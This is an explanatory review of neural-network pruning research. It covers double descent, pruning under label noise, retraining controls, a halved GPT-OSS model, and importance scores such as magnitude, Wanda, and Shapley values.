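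Dar and colleagues simulated both outcomes with 32 examples and up to 128 weights. When most of the signal was in the 20 inputs that varied most, the test error peaked at 32 weights and then fell steadily, and a large model did best. When most of the signal was in inputs that varied less, the error still fell after the peak, but the best model had fewer weights than examples.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, all of this is consistent with the split of test error into bias and variance. It does contradict the assumption that variance grows with every weight, and therefore the rule that a smaller model fits less noise. Cutting the 1,000-weight model to 110 weights and refitting it would multiply the error due to fitted noise by a hundred. He et al. found a similar peak in pruned neural networks.

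Theorists don't yet have a good replacement for counting weights. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) derives limits on test error from how far a network can be compressed. These limits are tight enough to predict double descent, but they are still lower for smaller models in cases where larger ones do better.

The height of the peak also depends on how the network is trained. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained networks on random labels, so there was nothing to learn. At the peak, a single trained network had about four times the loss of an average over many networks sampled during noisier training. The average's loss stayed near ln 10, which is the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes. Much of the peak therefore comes from relying on one arbitrary fit, and averaging can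 reduce it without pruning.

### Random pruning before training

*Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer network that sorts inputs into K classes. One half of each input contains the signal, a single nonzero number whose position identifies the class. The other half contains random noise in all d positions. Before training, a random mask keeps each first-layer weight with probability p and permanently deletes the rest.

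The network has m neurons for each class, so on average pm of them remain connected to that class's signal. If pm is at least some constant times log d, every class almost certainly keeps such a neuron, and that neuron receives the signal at full strength. Its response to noise adds up contributions from all d positions, so pruning shrinks it by a factor of √p. Training then amplifies the neurons that respond most to the signal. Yang and colleagues proved that the test loss is at most

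O(Kε) + exp(−n²/p)

where ε is the training loss reached and n the number of examples. This bound falls as more weights are deleted.

They also proved that extreme pruning fails. If p is about 1/(K·m·log d), the whole network has on average only 1/log d connections to any class's signal, so it usually has none. Training still drives the training loss toward zero because the network memorizes the noise, but the network does no better than guessing on new examples. The two thresholds differ by a factor of roughly K(log d)², and what happens between them is an open problem.

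The positive result shows only that an upper bound on the loss falls, which doesn't prove that the loss itself falls. The part of the bound that depends on p is also negligible even before pruning. With 100 examples and no pruning, exp(−n²) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, though this form of the theorem leaves out constants.

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of an actual gain. They trained networks with 150 neurons on 100 examples and averaged ten runs. Deleting 30% of the weights noticeably reduced the test error, while deleting more than half raised it sharply. With twice as much noise, the dense network did badly on new examples and mild pruning helped. Extra training can't explain these gains, because every network trained for 1,000 steps. The result at 30% may be partly luck, since it was the best of several pruning rates and the test set had only 100 examples.

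The result depends on the signal occupying a single position. Yang and colleagues note that if it were spread evenly over all positions, pruning would weaken signal and noise equally. The weights must also move far from their starting values during training. In very wide networks, where the weights hardly move, random pruning should hurt the signal more than the noise. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026) studied such networks with one hidden layer in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*. They found that random pruning only thins the connections evenly, whereas methods that use data to score connections before training keep more of the connections from informative inputs, which improves a bound on the test error.

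### Training a large model and cutting it down

*Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares training a small model from the start with training a large one and pruning it. One case is a linear model with 300 examples for every 1,000 inputs. All true weights are equal, but 100 of every 1,000 inputs have 25 times the variance of the others and so carry most of the signal.

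Surprisingly, fitting all 1,000 inputs and then keeping 100 by Brain Damage score gave a lower test error than fitting only the 100 informative inputs from the start. The signal from the other 900 inputs acted as noise for the small model, which fitted some of it. The large model accounted for part of that signal, so its estimates of the 100 important weights were better.

Their formulas show the size of the effect. If the outputs contain no other noise, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 3,400, the errors are approximately:

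| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Trained on the 100 informative inputs | 1,350 |
| Trained on all 1,000, then pruned to those 100 | 1,190 |
| Trained on all 1,000, not pruned | 980 |

Pruning the large model works better than training the small one, but deleting the weights raises the large model's error from 980 to 1,190. So this result supports training a large model first, and is not evidence that removing weights improves it.

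Retraining increases the error here. Refitting the 100 surviving weights on the same data gives exactly the small model, with its error of 1,350. Retraining helps when the inputs are strongly correlated. If every input is a copy of the same quantity, the large model spreads its prediction across all of them, so deleting most of the weights removes part of the prediction. Retraining the remaining weights makes up for the loss and brings the error back to that of the large model, but no lower.

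Chang and colleagues proved their formula for the error after magnitude pruning for the case where the inputs are independent Gaussians and the numbers of examples, inputs and surviving weights all grow in proportion. They also studied random-features models, two-layer networks that train only the second layer and leave the first at random values. They predicted these models' errors from an equivalent linear model and checked the predictions by simulation. The pruned and retrained models did best when the original had many more features than there were examples. Real networks don't always benefit from starting large. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), small networks with shapes chosen in advance did at least as well when trained from scratch as when pruned from larger networks.

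### How much of this applies to language models

Most of these results concern models that fit their training data perfectly. Language models usually train on their text only once or a few times, and their loss on it stays well above zero, so Dar and colleagues don't count them as a standard case for the theory. Double descent has been proved only for simple models, including linear and random-features ones, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes deep networks as more complex in this respect. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers train language models of increasing size. They suggest that weight penalties, early stopping and similar measures suppress it.

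A rough calculation suggests that pruning a large language model would do little to reduce the error from fitted noise. Xu and colleagues trained about eight billion weights on 200 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per weight. If the regression formula applied, the weights would add only about 4% of the noise variance to the test error. Deleting a tenth of them, even if they were all useless, would reduce the error by less than half a percent of the noise variance. Tokens are not independent examples and a transformer is not a linear model, so the estimate could be far off. Pruning may help more in a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

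*Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (Koyuncu, 2026) analyzes deleting weights from a trained network. If a neuron has many weights and its weight vector points in a random direction, deleting the smallest 40% turns the vector by only about 11 degrees, because those weights hold about 3.5% of its squared length. This helps explain why pruning often does little damage, but not why it might improve performance.

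*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) treats a layer's weights as the sum of a structured part and a random part. Under its assumptions, removing the random part from a very large layer lowers the training loss, but only by reducing the weight penalty included in that loss. The network's predictions on the training examples hardly change, so this result gives no reason to expect fewer errors on new ones.

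## Experiments that remove weights and then retrain

Two extra networks are needed to separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of retraining. One gets the additional training but keeps all its weights, and the other is small from the start and gets only the normal training. Jin, Carbin and colleagues trained both kinds for five image classifiers in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022). On ordinary data, the extra training was enough to produce the whole gain from pruning and retraining. When many of the training images had wrong labels, most of the gain came from the smaller size.

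### More training and fewer weights in one recipe

The recipe that they studied is iterative magnitude pruning with learning-rate rewinding. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and engineers usually start it high and lower it in stages. For VGG-16, one of the five classifiers, Jin and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten after 80 passes through the training images and again after 120, finishing at pass 160. Pruning then goes as follows:

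1. Train the network to the end of this schedule.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Set the learning rate back to its value at pass 10, leave the surviving weights as they are, and run the rest of the schedule again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

Eleven rounds of pruning and retraining leave 8.6% of the weights. They also add 1,650 passes through the training data to the original 160, so the pruned network has trained about eleven times as long as the dense one. The learning rate has jumped back up eleven times too, and such cycles may improve generalization even without pruning.

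The other four classifiers were LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; ResNet-20, trained like VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes; ResNet-32, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of such photographs; and ResNet-50, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers ran every experiment three times. They chose the best sparsity on a separate set of validation images and then measured the error on test images, so luck in picking the best round has little effect on their results.

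### The same schedule without removing anything

To isolate the training, Jin and colleagues put the dense network through the whole schedule, round after round, and skipped step 2. To isolate the size, they trained a series of dense networks, each 20% narrower than the last (with fewer neurons or filters per layer), for the normal number of passes. These are the test errors on the original datasets:

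| Network | Dense | Pruned and retrained | Dense, long schedule | Narrower, normal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |

The pruned networks beat the dense network trained on its ordinary schedule every time, as pruning papers usually report. But the dense network did as well or better when it was trained on the same schedule as the pruned ones. For ResNet-50, the pruned network and the long-trained dense network both had an error of 23.4%. The narrower networks did worse than the pruned ones on four of the five benchmarks, all except LeNet, and were no better than the ordinary dense network on the CIFAR images.

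Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The researchers used a loose standard, counting two results as different if their averages over three runs were at least one standard deviation apart. Still, the long-trained dense network matches or beats the pruned one in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing weights helped.

The choice of weights to remove didn't change this. Jin and colleagues tried four other versions of the recipe, including one that deletes weights at random, and the long-trained dense network matched or beat them all on the photographs. The only exception was on the digits, where a version that also resets the surviving weights to their early values reached 1.5%. They suspect this happened because LeNet's training had no other protection against overfitting.

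The training loss also fits this explanation. At the best sparsity, the pruned networks fitted the training images as well as the dense networks or better. The dense networks could also have reached the lower loss, but their training stopped too early. Most of the improvement was on a minority of images. The researchers scored each training image by how far a partly trained network's prediction was from the label, because images with large errors change the weights most. The average loss changed between 3.5 and 71 times as much on the top fifth of images as on the rest.

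The training images on which pruning lowers the loss most matter for test accuracy. The researchers removed the 20% of images with the largest reductions, retrained the dense network, and compared it with a dense network trained without a random 20%. Test error was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher for the first network on four of the five benchmarks, with no clear difference on CIFAR-100.

### When the labels are wrong

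The results change when the training data contain many errors. Jin and colleagues picked a share of the training images at random and gave each of them a wrong label, leaving the test images alone. They used 5%, 10% and 15% wrong labels for LeNet, 15%, 30% and 60% for the three CIFAR classifiers, and 15% for ResNet-50, which makes 13 benchmarks. The best pruned network had a lower test error than the dense one on 11 of them and matched it on the other two. For VGG-16 they put the gains at 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points as the noise rose. (Their tables give two different errors for the pruned network at 60% noise, so the last gain could also be about 37 points.)

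Long training no longer accounted for this. The dense network on the long schedule did worse than the pruned one on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. It did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an error of 25.95% against 26.15%. VGG-16 shows the largest contrast:

| Wrong labels | Dense | Pruned and retrained | Dense, long schedule | Narrower, normal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
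| 15% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 25.3% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

With 60% wrong labels, the long schedule alone lowered VGG-16's error by about 3 points, and narrowing alone lowered it by 36. With no wrong labels, the long schedule gave almost the whole gain and narrowing gave none. But VGG-16 is an extreme case. For ResNet-32 with 60% wrong labels, pruning lowered the error from 61.0% to 55.8%, and narrowing lowered it to 57.9%.

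A network can get three quarters of the test images right even when most of its training labels were wrong, because the correct label can still be the most common one for each kind of image. At 60% noise, 40% of cat pictures still carry the label "cat", and the rest are spread over nine other labels, each on less than 7% of the pictures. A network that learns only what cat pictures have in common will therefore answer "cat", but one with enough spare capacity to learn each picture separately will also learn the wrong labels.

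The training losses show that VGG-16 memorized the wrong labels when dense, but came close to learning only the true classes and the overall rate of errors when pruned. On the wrongly labelled images, the dense network had a loss of 0.27, which means that it typically gave the wrong label a probability of about 76%. The pruned network had a loss of 2.55, a probability of about 8%. A network that had learned every picture's true class and the overall rate of errors, but had not memorized individual pictures, would give each wrong label a probability of 6.7%, a loss of 2.7. On the correctly labelled images, such a network would have a loss of 0.9, and the pruned network's was 1.17.

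Jin and colleagues then dropped every training image that the pruned network misclassified and trained a dense network on the rest, for the same number of steps as before. At 60% noise, the dense VGG-16 had an error of 17.8%, compared with 25% for the pruned network. On the other noisy benchmarks, it also matched or beat the pruned network. So pruning helped by keeping the network from learning the wrong labels, and cleaning the data does this better when possible.

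The narrower networks in the tables also had less training than the pruned ones, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison in which they pruned in a single round and trained the narrower networks on an equally long schedule. On the noisy benchmarks, the two had similar test errors, and in both the training loss rose mainly on the images that change the weights most. This is the strongest evidence that the number of weights itself matters here, as expected under the bias-variance account.

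Deleting weights at random gave a lower test error than deleting the smallest weights on 9 of the 13 noisy benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, the error was 53.6% with random deletion and 55.8% with deletion of the smallest weights. Random deletion is not always better, though. For VGG-16 at 15% noise, it gave an error of 14.7%, against 12.5% for deleting the smallest weights. Resetting the surviving weights to their early values after each cut also helped. For LeNet at 15% noise, resetting reduced the error to 4.4%, compared with 10.0% when training continued from the existing weights and 13.4% for the dense network. One plausible reason is that a fully trained network has already memorized the wrong labels, and continuing from its weights preserves some of that memorization.

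### Pruning can make overfitting worse first

An engineer with badly labelled data might conclude from this that any pruning will help. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found that a moderate amount can hurt. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR and a reduced version of ImageNet with 20%, 40% or 80% wrong labels, removed 20% of the remaining weights at a time, and recorded accuracy at every step. Four phases appeared in turn:

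- Light: the network has so many weights that it loses neither training nor test accuracy.
- Critical: training accuracy stays close to its old level while test accuracy falls, then starts to recover.
- Sweet: training accuracy drops, because the network can no longer memorize the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises to a peak.
- Collapsed: too few weights are left, and both accuracies fall.

In the previous section's linear regression, the error from fitting noise also rose and then fell as the number of weights decreased from above the number of examples to below it.

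He and colleagues saw this pattern with three rules for choosing which weights to remove, four ways of retraining and three kinds of label error. In most of their experiments, they reset the surviving weights to near their starting values after every cut, then trained for about as long as they had trained the dense network. The pruned networks therefore did not accumulate training from one round to the next, so extra training is unlikely to explain the gains in the sweet phase.

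The two sets of results are compatible. Jin and colleagues reported test error at the sparsity with the best validation error, which on noisy data falls in the sweet phase, while the dip occurs at lower sparsity. Their loss measurements give slight evidence of the dip. ResNet-20 networks that kept more than a tenth of their weights had a slightly lower loss on the wrong labels than the dense network, so they had fitted the noise a little better.

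The dip also depends on when one measures accuracy. He and colleagues measured it after the last training pass. The best accuracy at any point during training generally rose as they removed weights, with only a slight drop in the critical phase. Stopping training early, when validation accuracy peaks, would therefore avoid most of the harm. The dip did not appear when the labels were correct. They suggest that in that case it may be too small to see among ordinary fluctuations, or that other effects of pruning cancel it.

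Their findings do conflict with the view that the gains many papers report from light pruning come from the sweet phase. Under label noise, that phase generally begins only after more than 90% of the weights are removed. With more wrong labels, the sweet phase begins at even higher sparsity and the critical phase begins at lower sparsity. When light pruning on fairly clean data was followed by retraining, the long-trained dense network did just as well.

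Nobody has fully explained the dip in test accuracy. An explanatory post on *Sparse double descent where network pruning aggravates overfitting* asks why removing weights while training accuracy is still near 100% makes a network fit noise more harmfully, instead of making it forget some complicated but real feature. In linear regression, this happens because fewer weights must take larger values to fit the same errors. The paper measures something similar in neural networks, the distance between the initial and final weights. On MNIST, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest. The match was looser on CIFAR, and the paper presents the distance as a promising but unproven measure.

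The post also compares random pruning with magnitude pruning. With random pruning, the network loses the ability to fit all its training labels at a lower sparsity, because random pruning does more damage per deleted weight. This may partly explain why random deletion did well against wrong labels in the experiments of Jin and colleagues.

### Disturbing the network instead of shrinking it

Deleting part of a network during training makes the network smaller, but it also disrupts the remaining parts, which had come to rely on the deleted part. Recovering from this disruption may improve the network.

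Bartoldson, Barbu and Erlebacher (2018), in *Enhancing the Regularization Effect of Weight Pruning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.25 million weights, 1.18 million of them in a single layer. After each pass through the training data, from the third onward, they set the largest weights in that layer to zero but let them continue training, and removed a random few from the list of weights to delete. At pass 17 of 20, they permanently deleted about 90% of the layer. Test accuracy averaged 78% over ten runs, compared with 74.2% for the dense network and 76.5% for a version with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. Targeting the smallest weights instead gave no significant gain.

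This is close to the opposite of how importance scores are meant to be used, and it suggests that deleting the weights whose removal hurts more can work better if training continues afterwards. Extra training cannot explain the gain, since the pruning took place within the normal 20 passes. But the baseline was weak. The dense network started to overfit after about five passes, so stopping it earlier might have captured some of the gain, and its 74% accuracy was far below the 93% that VGG-16 reached on the same test images.

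Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, tested the idea more carefully. They defined the instability of a cut as the share of test accuracy that the network loses immediately after it:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Instability is the share of its accuracy that a network loses when weights are removed, so a drop from 80% to 60% is an instability of 25%. They trained two larger classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and removed whole filters during training. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over an image to detect a pattern. The number of filters removed from each layer was the same in every run, totaling 42% of all weights in VGG11 and 46% in ResNet18. They varied which filters they removed and how many they removed at once.

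The pruned versions of VGG11 had about the same number of weights but differed in final test accuracy, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine how well a network generalizes. Less stable pruning tended to give higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters caused the largest drops in accuracy, but within a few passes through the training data the networks recovered to a higher accuracy than before.

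When the researchers removed 59% of ResNet18's weights instead of 46%, pruning the largest filters no longer beat pruning the smallest. Enlarging a cut that was already very disruptive also hurt performance. The link held for ResNets trained in the usual way, with weight decay and randomly shifted and flipped images. But the correlations are only among pruned networks, so ranking high among them does not guarantee a gain over the dense network.

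Bartoldson and colleagues' best evidence that disturbance matters came from removing weights temporarily. They set the same filters to zero for 50 training steps, about an eighth of a pass through the training data, and then let them train again. The final accuracy was almost the same as after permanent removal, even though the network ended with all its weights. Letting the filters start training again immediately did not have this effect. Adding random noise to the weights for about three passes, without deleting any, also raised accuracy substantially. These networks therefore did not need to be smaller to gain accuracy.

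The result does not carry over to data with many wrong labels. He and colleagues took a ResNet-18 from the sweet phase, trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, and restored its deleted weights, starting them at zero. They then trained the whole network for another 160 passes at a very low learning rate, and it overfitted badly. With that many wrong labels, the weights have to stay removed, because the network will use them to memorize the errors. With correct labels, there is much less for the restored weights to memorize, so removing them temporarily can be enough.

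The two groups also disagree about why disturbance would help. Bartoldson et al. found that less stable pruning led to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less, and that flatter solutions had higher test accuracy. He et al. could not explain their curve this way. They had to measure flatness indirectly, by restoring the deleted weights and continuing to train. The networks that had been sparser ended in sharper solutions, although some of them had generalized best while sparse. This is weak evidence against the flatness explanation in general, because the networks they measured were not the ones whose accuracy they wanted to explain.

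### What an average can hide

All of these gains are in average accuracy, which can rise even when accuracy on rare cases falls. Suppose a hypothetical test has 10,000 images, 100 of which show rare cases. If pruning corrects 60 errors on the common images and adds 30 on the rare ones, accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points overall but falls by 30 points on the rare cases.

According to Jin and colleagues, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019) found that compression can disproportionately harm predictions on the under-represented part of the data. They also cite *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein and colleagues, 2021), which found that pruned networks could keep their test accuracy and still do worse than dense networks on noisy inputs and on data unlike the training data.

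Jin and colleagues reply that, in their experiments, a pruned network did worse on some group of examples only at fairly high sparsity. At lower sparsity it fitted almost every group better than the dense network did, and it improved most on the hardest images. They also point out that narrower dense networks lose accuracy on the same sorts of examples, so the harm comes from having fewer weights and is not specific to pruning.

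The reply is fair, but it answers a narrower question. These experiments group training images by how badly a partly trained network predicted them. Images of a rare class, or of people whom the data under-represent, could be spread over several groups. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study whether pruning affects some classes more than others.

The researchers also inspected the training images whose loss rose most under pruning, and what they found gives some reason for concern. Some of the images had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, but most were unusual examples of their class. A network without the capacity to memorize a mislabelled truck may also be unable to learn a correctly labelled truck seen from an odd angle. The researchers did find that such images lower average accuracy. When they added a set of them equal to 1% of the full dataset to a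 reduced training set, error was up to 0.54 points higher than when they added random images. This is the right test for average accuracy, but it can't rule out worse results on a few rare cases.

### A halved language model

The experiments above date from 2018 to 2022 and all used image classifiers, most of them small by today's standards. The balance between the effects of extra training and smaller size may be different in language models. These models learn from text in which the next word is often truly unpredictable, which resembles label noise in some ways, but they seldom memorize most of their training data. The experiment by Xu and colleagues on the Llama-3.1-8B architecture doesn't show whether the balance is different, because it had no long-trained dense network for comparison.

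In an August 2026 press article, *AI 模型參數減半更智慧 Multiverse Computing 新技術提升效能*, 林 (2026) reported that the company Multiverse Computing had cut OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS from 120 billion to 60 billion weights, and that the smaller model beat the original on seven of nine tests.

The company's own paper describes a different comparison. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Healing*, built the small model in three steps:

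1. They halved the number of weights with a proprietary method that changes the model's architecture.
2. They trained the halved model, with 16 bits per weight, to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the next token. This kind of training is called distillation.
3. They reduced most of the weights to 4 bits each and ran the distillation again for 400 steps, with the original model as the teacher once more.

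The seven-of-nine result comes from comparing the final model (step 3) with its own halved 16-bit version (step 2). The final model matched or beat that version on seven tests and lost on the other two by 0.2 and 1.4 points. Against the original model, it tied at best. It scored 66.5 against 66.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, which Ryskulov and colleagues treat as a tie. It trailed by 1.6 points on graduate-level science questions, 3.4 on following instructions, 4.2 on general knowledge and 7.3 on reasoning over long documents.

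The wording of the company's announcement may have caused the confusion. The announcement, a blog post by Tiene, García-Ferrero and colleagues with the same title as the paper, *Quantization-Aware Healing*, advertised a model "that outperforms its full-precision original". The original GPT-OSS already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so "full-precision original" presumably means the halved 16-bit model.

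Ryskulov and colleagues attribute the gain to the second round of distillation, which the 16-bit version never had. They say their results do not show that 4-bit weights are better. Testing their explanation would require giving the 16-bit model the same 400 steps, but the paper includes neither that run nor a full-size model with comparable extra training. The full-size model already matches its own probabilities, so distilling it from itself would be pointless. The full-size control would need another kind of training, such as ordinary next-token prediction on the same texts.

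More training of that kind may not help, either. The researchers compared distillation with ordinary next-token training on a smaller model, cut from 20 billion weights to 9 billion. Both methods reached similar average scores on three tests, 54.9 and 54.6. With further training, the distilled model stayed within about two points of its best score, while the model given next-token training lost nearly 19 points by step 1,200. A full-size control could therefore do better or worse in a comparison depending on when the researchers stopped training it.

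Every score in the paper is from one run, and some tests are small. The final model beat the 16-bit one by 5.6 points, or fewer than two problems, on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The best-supported finding is that a damaged model improves when it is trained a second time with the original as its teacher. On the tests where the paper reports a clear difference from the original, halving the weights lowered performance, and retraining recovered only part of the loss.

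## Importance scores and how well they predict the effect of removal

Measuring the effect of removing each weight in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 250 years at one test per second. Importance scores are much faster because engineers can compute them for all weights at once from a small set of calibration examples.

Removing parameters at random did surprisingly well in the label-noise experiments of Jin and colleagues, but they retrained their networks after every round of pruning. Language models are expensive to retrain, so engineers often skip retraining after pruning, which leaves nothing to compensate for removing the wrong parameters.

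### Estimating a removal without carrying it out

In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a neuron as

ρᵢ = E(without neuron i) − E(with neuron i)

where E is the error on the training set. This is the removal effect, and measuring it takes a full pass through the training data for every neuron. As a shortcut, they multiplied each neuron's output by a number αᵢ, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the neuron is off, and used the slope of the error at αᵢ = 1:

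ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

One backward pass gives this slope for every neuron. The estimate assumes the error keeps changing at the same rate from α = 1 to α = 0. It can be negative, which suggests that the neuron does harm. Mozer and Smolensky always removed the neuron with the lowest estimate, so they removed such neurons first.

One test of importance scores used a network that tells eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features. Two different pairs of features are each enough to solve the problem. Repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring input and retraining left one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Picking two features at random would work 9.5% of the time, because only 2 of the 21 pairs are sufficient.

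The estimate went wrong with the usual squared error. One network had a hidden neuron for a rule that covers 15 of 16 cases and another for the single exception. With squared error, the rule neuron scored 0.029 and the exception neuron 0.033, so the less important neuron ranked higher. The slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as an output approaches its target, so the cases that the network already gets right hardly count. With the absolute error, the rule neuron scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17.

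### From gradient times weight to magnitude

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put the same kind of switch on every connection. The slope of the loss with respect to the switch is gᵢwᵢ, the gradient times the weight, so the estimated removal effect is −gᵢwᵢ, the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Their score is its absolute value as a share of the total:

sᵢ = |gᵢwᵢ| / Σₖ|gₖwₖ|

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used a similar score for whole filters: the absolute value of the filter's output times the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, went back to the weights and added up squares over all the weights in a filter:

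s = Σᵢ (gᵢwᵢ)²

These scores all assume that the loss changes roughly linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero, and that the rest of the network stays in place.

For a weight that connects an input x to a neuron, the gradient is x times the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. On one example, then, the size of gw is the product of three things: the size of the weight, the size of the input, and how strongly the loss responds to the neuron. Two cheaper scores leave some of these out. Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, drops the response of the loss:

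s = |w| · ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of x² over all tokens in the calibration set. Magnitude pruning also drops the input, leaving s = |w|. Wanda in effect treats every neuron's output as equally important, and magnitude pruning does the same and also treats all inputs as equally large.

Suppose a neuron has one input with a root-mean-square size of 10 and a weight of 0.1, and another with a size of 0.1 and a weight of 2. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.1, which changes the neuron's output by about 1. Wanda scores that weight 1 and the other 0.2, so it deletes the weight of 2, which changes the output by about 0.2.

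In large language models, a few of the internal values that weights take as input are about 100 times larger than the rest, according to Sun and colleagues. When they deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning and to 7.26 with Wanda. Much of the difference comes from comparing weights whose inputs differ in size. When they compared only weights that share an input, both methods reached a perplexity of 8.86, because the input's size no longer affected the ranking.

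Wanda is also a simplified Optimal Brain Damage score for a single layer. Deleting one weight adds exactly w²‖x‖², the square of its Wanda score, to the layer-by-layer objective ‖XW − XŴ‖². Adding up these squares to estimate the effect of deleting several weights ignores correlations between the inputs.

### Absolute values and squares hide harm

Give the neuron a third weight, −0.1, on another input of 10, and suppose that on one example the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit that the neuron's output rises. The scores are then:

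| Weight | Input | Magnitude | Wanda | (gw)² | Estimated removal effect, −gw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

Deleting the weight of 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.5, and deleting the weight of −0.1 should raise it by 0.5. Magnitude, Wanda and the squared score rank these two weights equally. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights therefore removes a harmful weight only if its effect is small, and keeps the most harmful weights along with the most useful ones.

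Researchers have dropped the sign for different reasons before and after training. Lee and colleagues compute their score before training, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can still adjust its weight. After training, the gradient averaged over the training set is near zero, so the signed score gw also averages about zero for every part. If gw is +3 on half the batches of training examples and −3 on the other half, its average is 0 but its average square is 9. The squared score therefore measures how strongly a part affects individual batches, but is a poor measure of whether the part helps overall.

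A 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues gives experimental evidence for ranking filters by the absolute change in loss when they are removed. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognize 200 species of birds and measured the change in loss from removing each of its 4,224 filters. Then they deleted filters one after another in ranked order, without retraining or updating the ranking. Training accuracy was higher when they started with the filters whose removal changed the loss least in absolute terms than when they started with those whose removal lowered it most. Each removal that seemed helpful was a large change to the network, and these changes accumulated.

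That is a good argument against deleting many parts based on measurements made one at a time. It does not rule out harmful parts, and Molchanov and colleagues report in their 2019 paper that removing some neurons lowers the loss. They attribute this to training on small batches of limited data and to networks that stop at saddle points. Repeating the measurement after each deletion avoids part of the problem. In the first layer of a small image classifier, repeatedly deleting the filter that was best to remove and then measuring again came close to the best possible combination, as long as few filters were removed.

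### Averaging over the order of removal

Direct ablation measures each part with all the others present. The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, averages a part's removal effect over every order in which someone could take the network apart:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders [L(R ∪ {i}) − L(R)]

Here n is the number of parts, R is the set of parts removed before part i, and L(R) is the loss without them. The Shapley values of all parts add up to the effect of removing everything, but the effects of removing each part alone generally do not. If two parts do the same job, removing either alone doesn't change the loss, but each part's Shapley value is half the increase in loss from removing both.

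The two-weight network from the theory section shows how the Shapley value and direct ablation can disagree. Its loss on new examples is 0.32 when dense, 0.02 without w₁, 0.37 without w₂ and 1.57 without both. Deleting w₁ first lowers the loss by 0.30, while deleting it after w₂ raises the loss by 1.20. The average change is +0.45, so w₁ has a positive Shapley value and counts as useful, even though deleting it alone gives the lowest loss of the four options. The Shapley value is signed, but it averages over cases that include a nearly empty network, and that average isn't needed to decide whether to remove a single part.

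A model with 32 layers has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ removal orders, so researchers have to estimate a layer's average effect across them. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) does this for language models using a surrogate that needs less compute. The layers it chose to remove gave the lowest or nearly the lowest perplexity among several layer-removal methods, and its advantage was larger when more layers were removed. This makes sense, because interactions between layers should matter more as more of them are removed.

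### Checking scores against measured removals

Researchers usually test a score by ranking parts with it, ranking them again by direct ablation, and computing the rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For VGG-16 on the bird photographs, Molchanov and colleagues found an average correlation within layers of 0.73 for gradient times activation and 0.27 for magnitude. For AlexNet, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.57. How well magnitude predicts the effect of removal therefore varies between networks.

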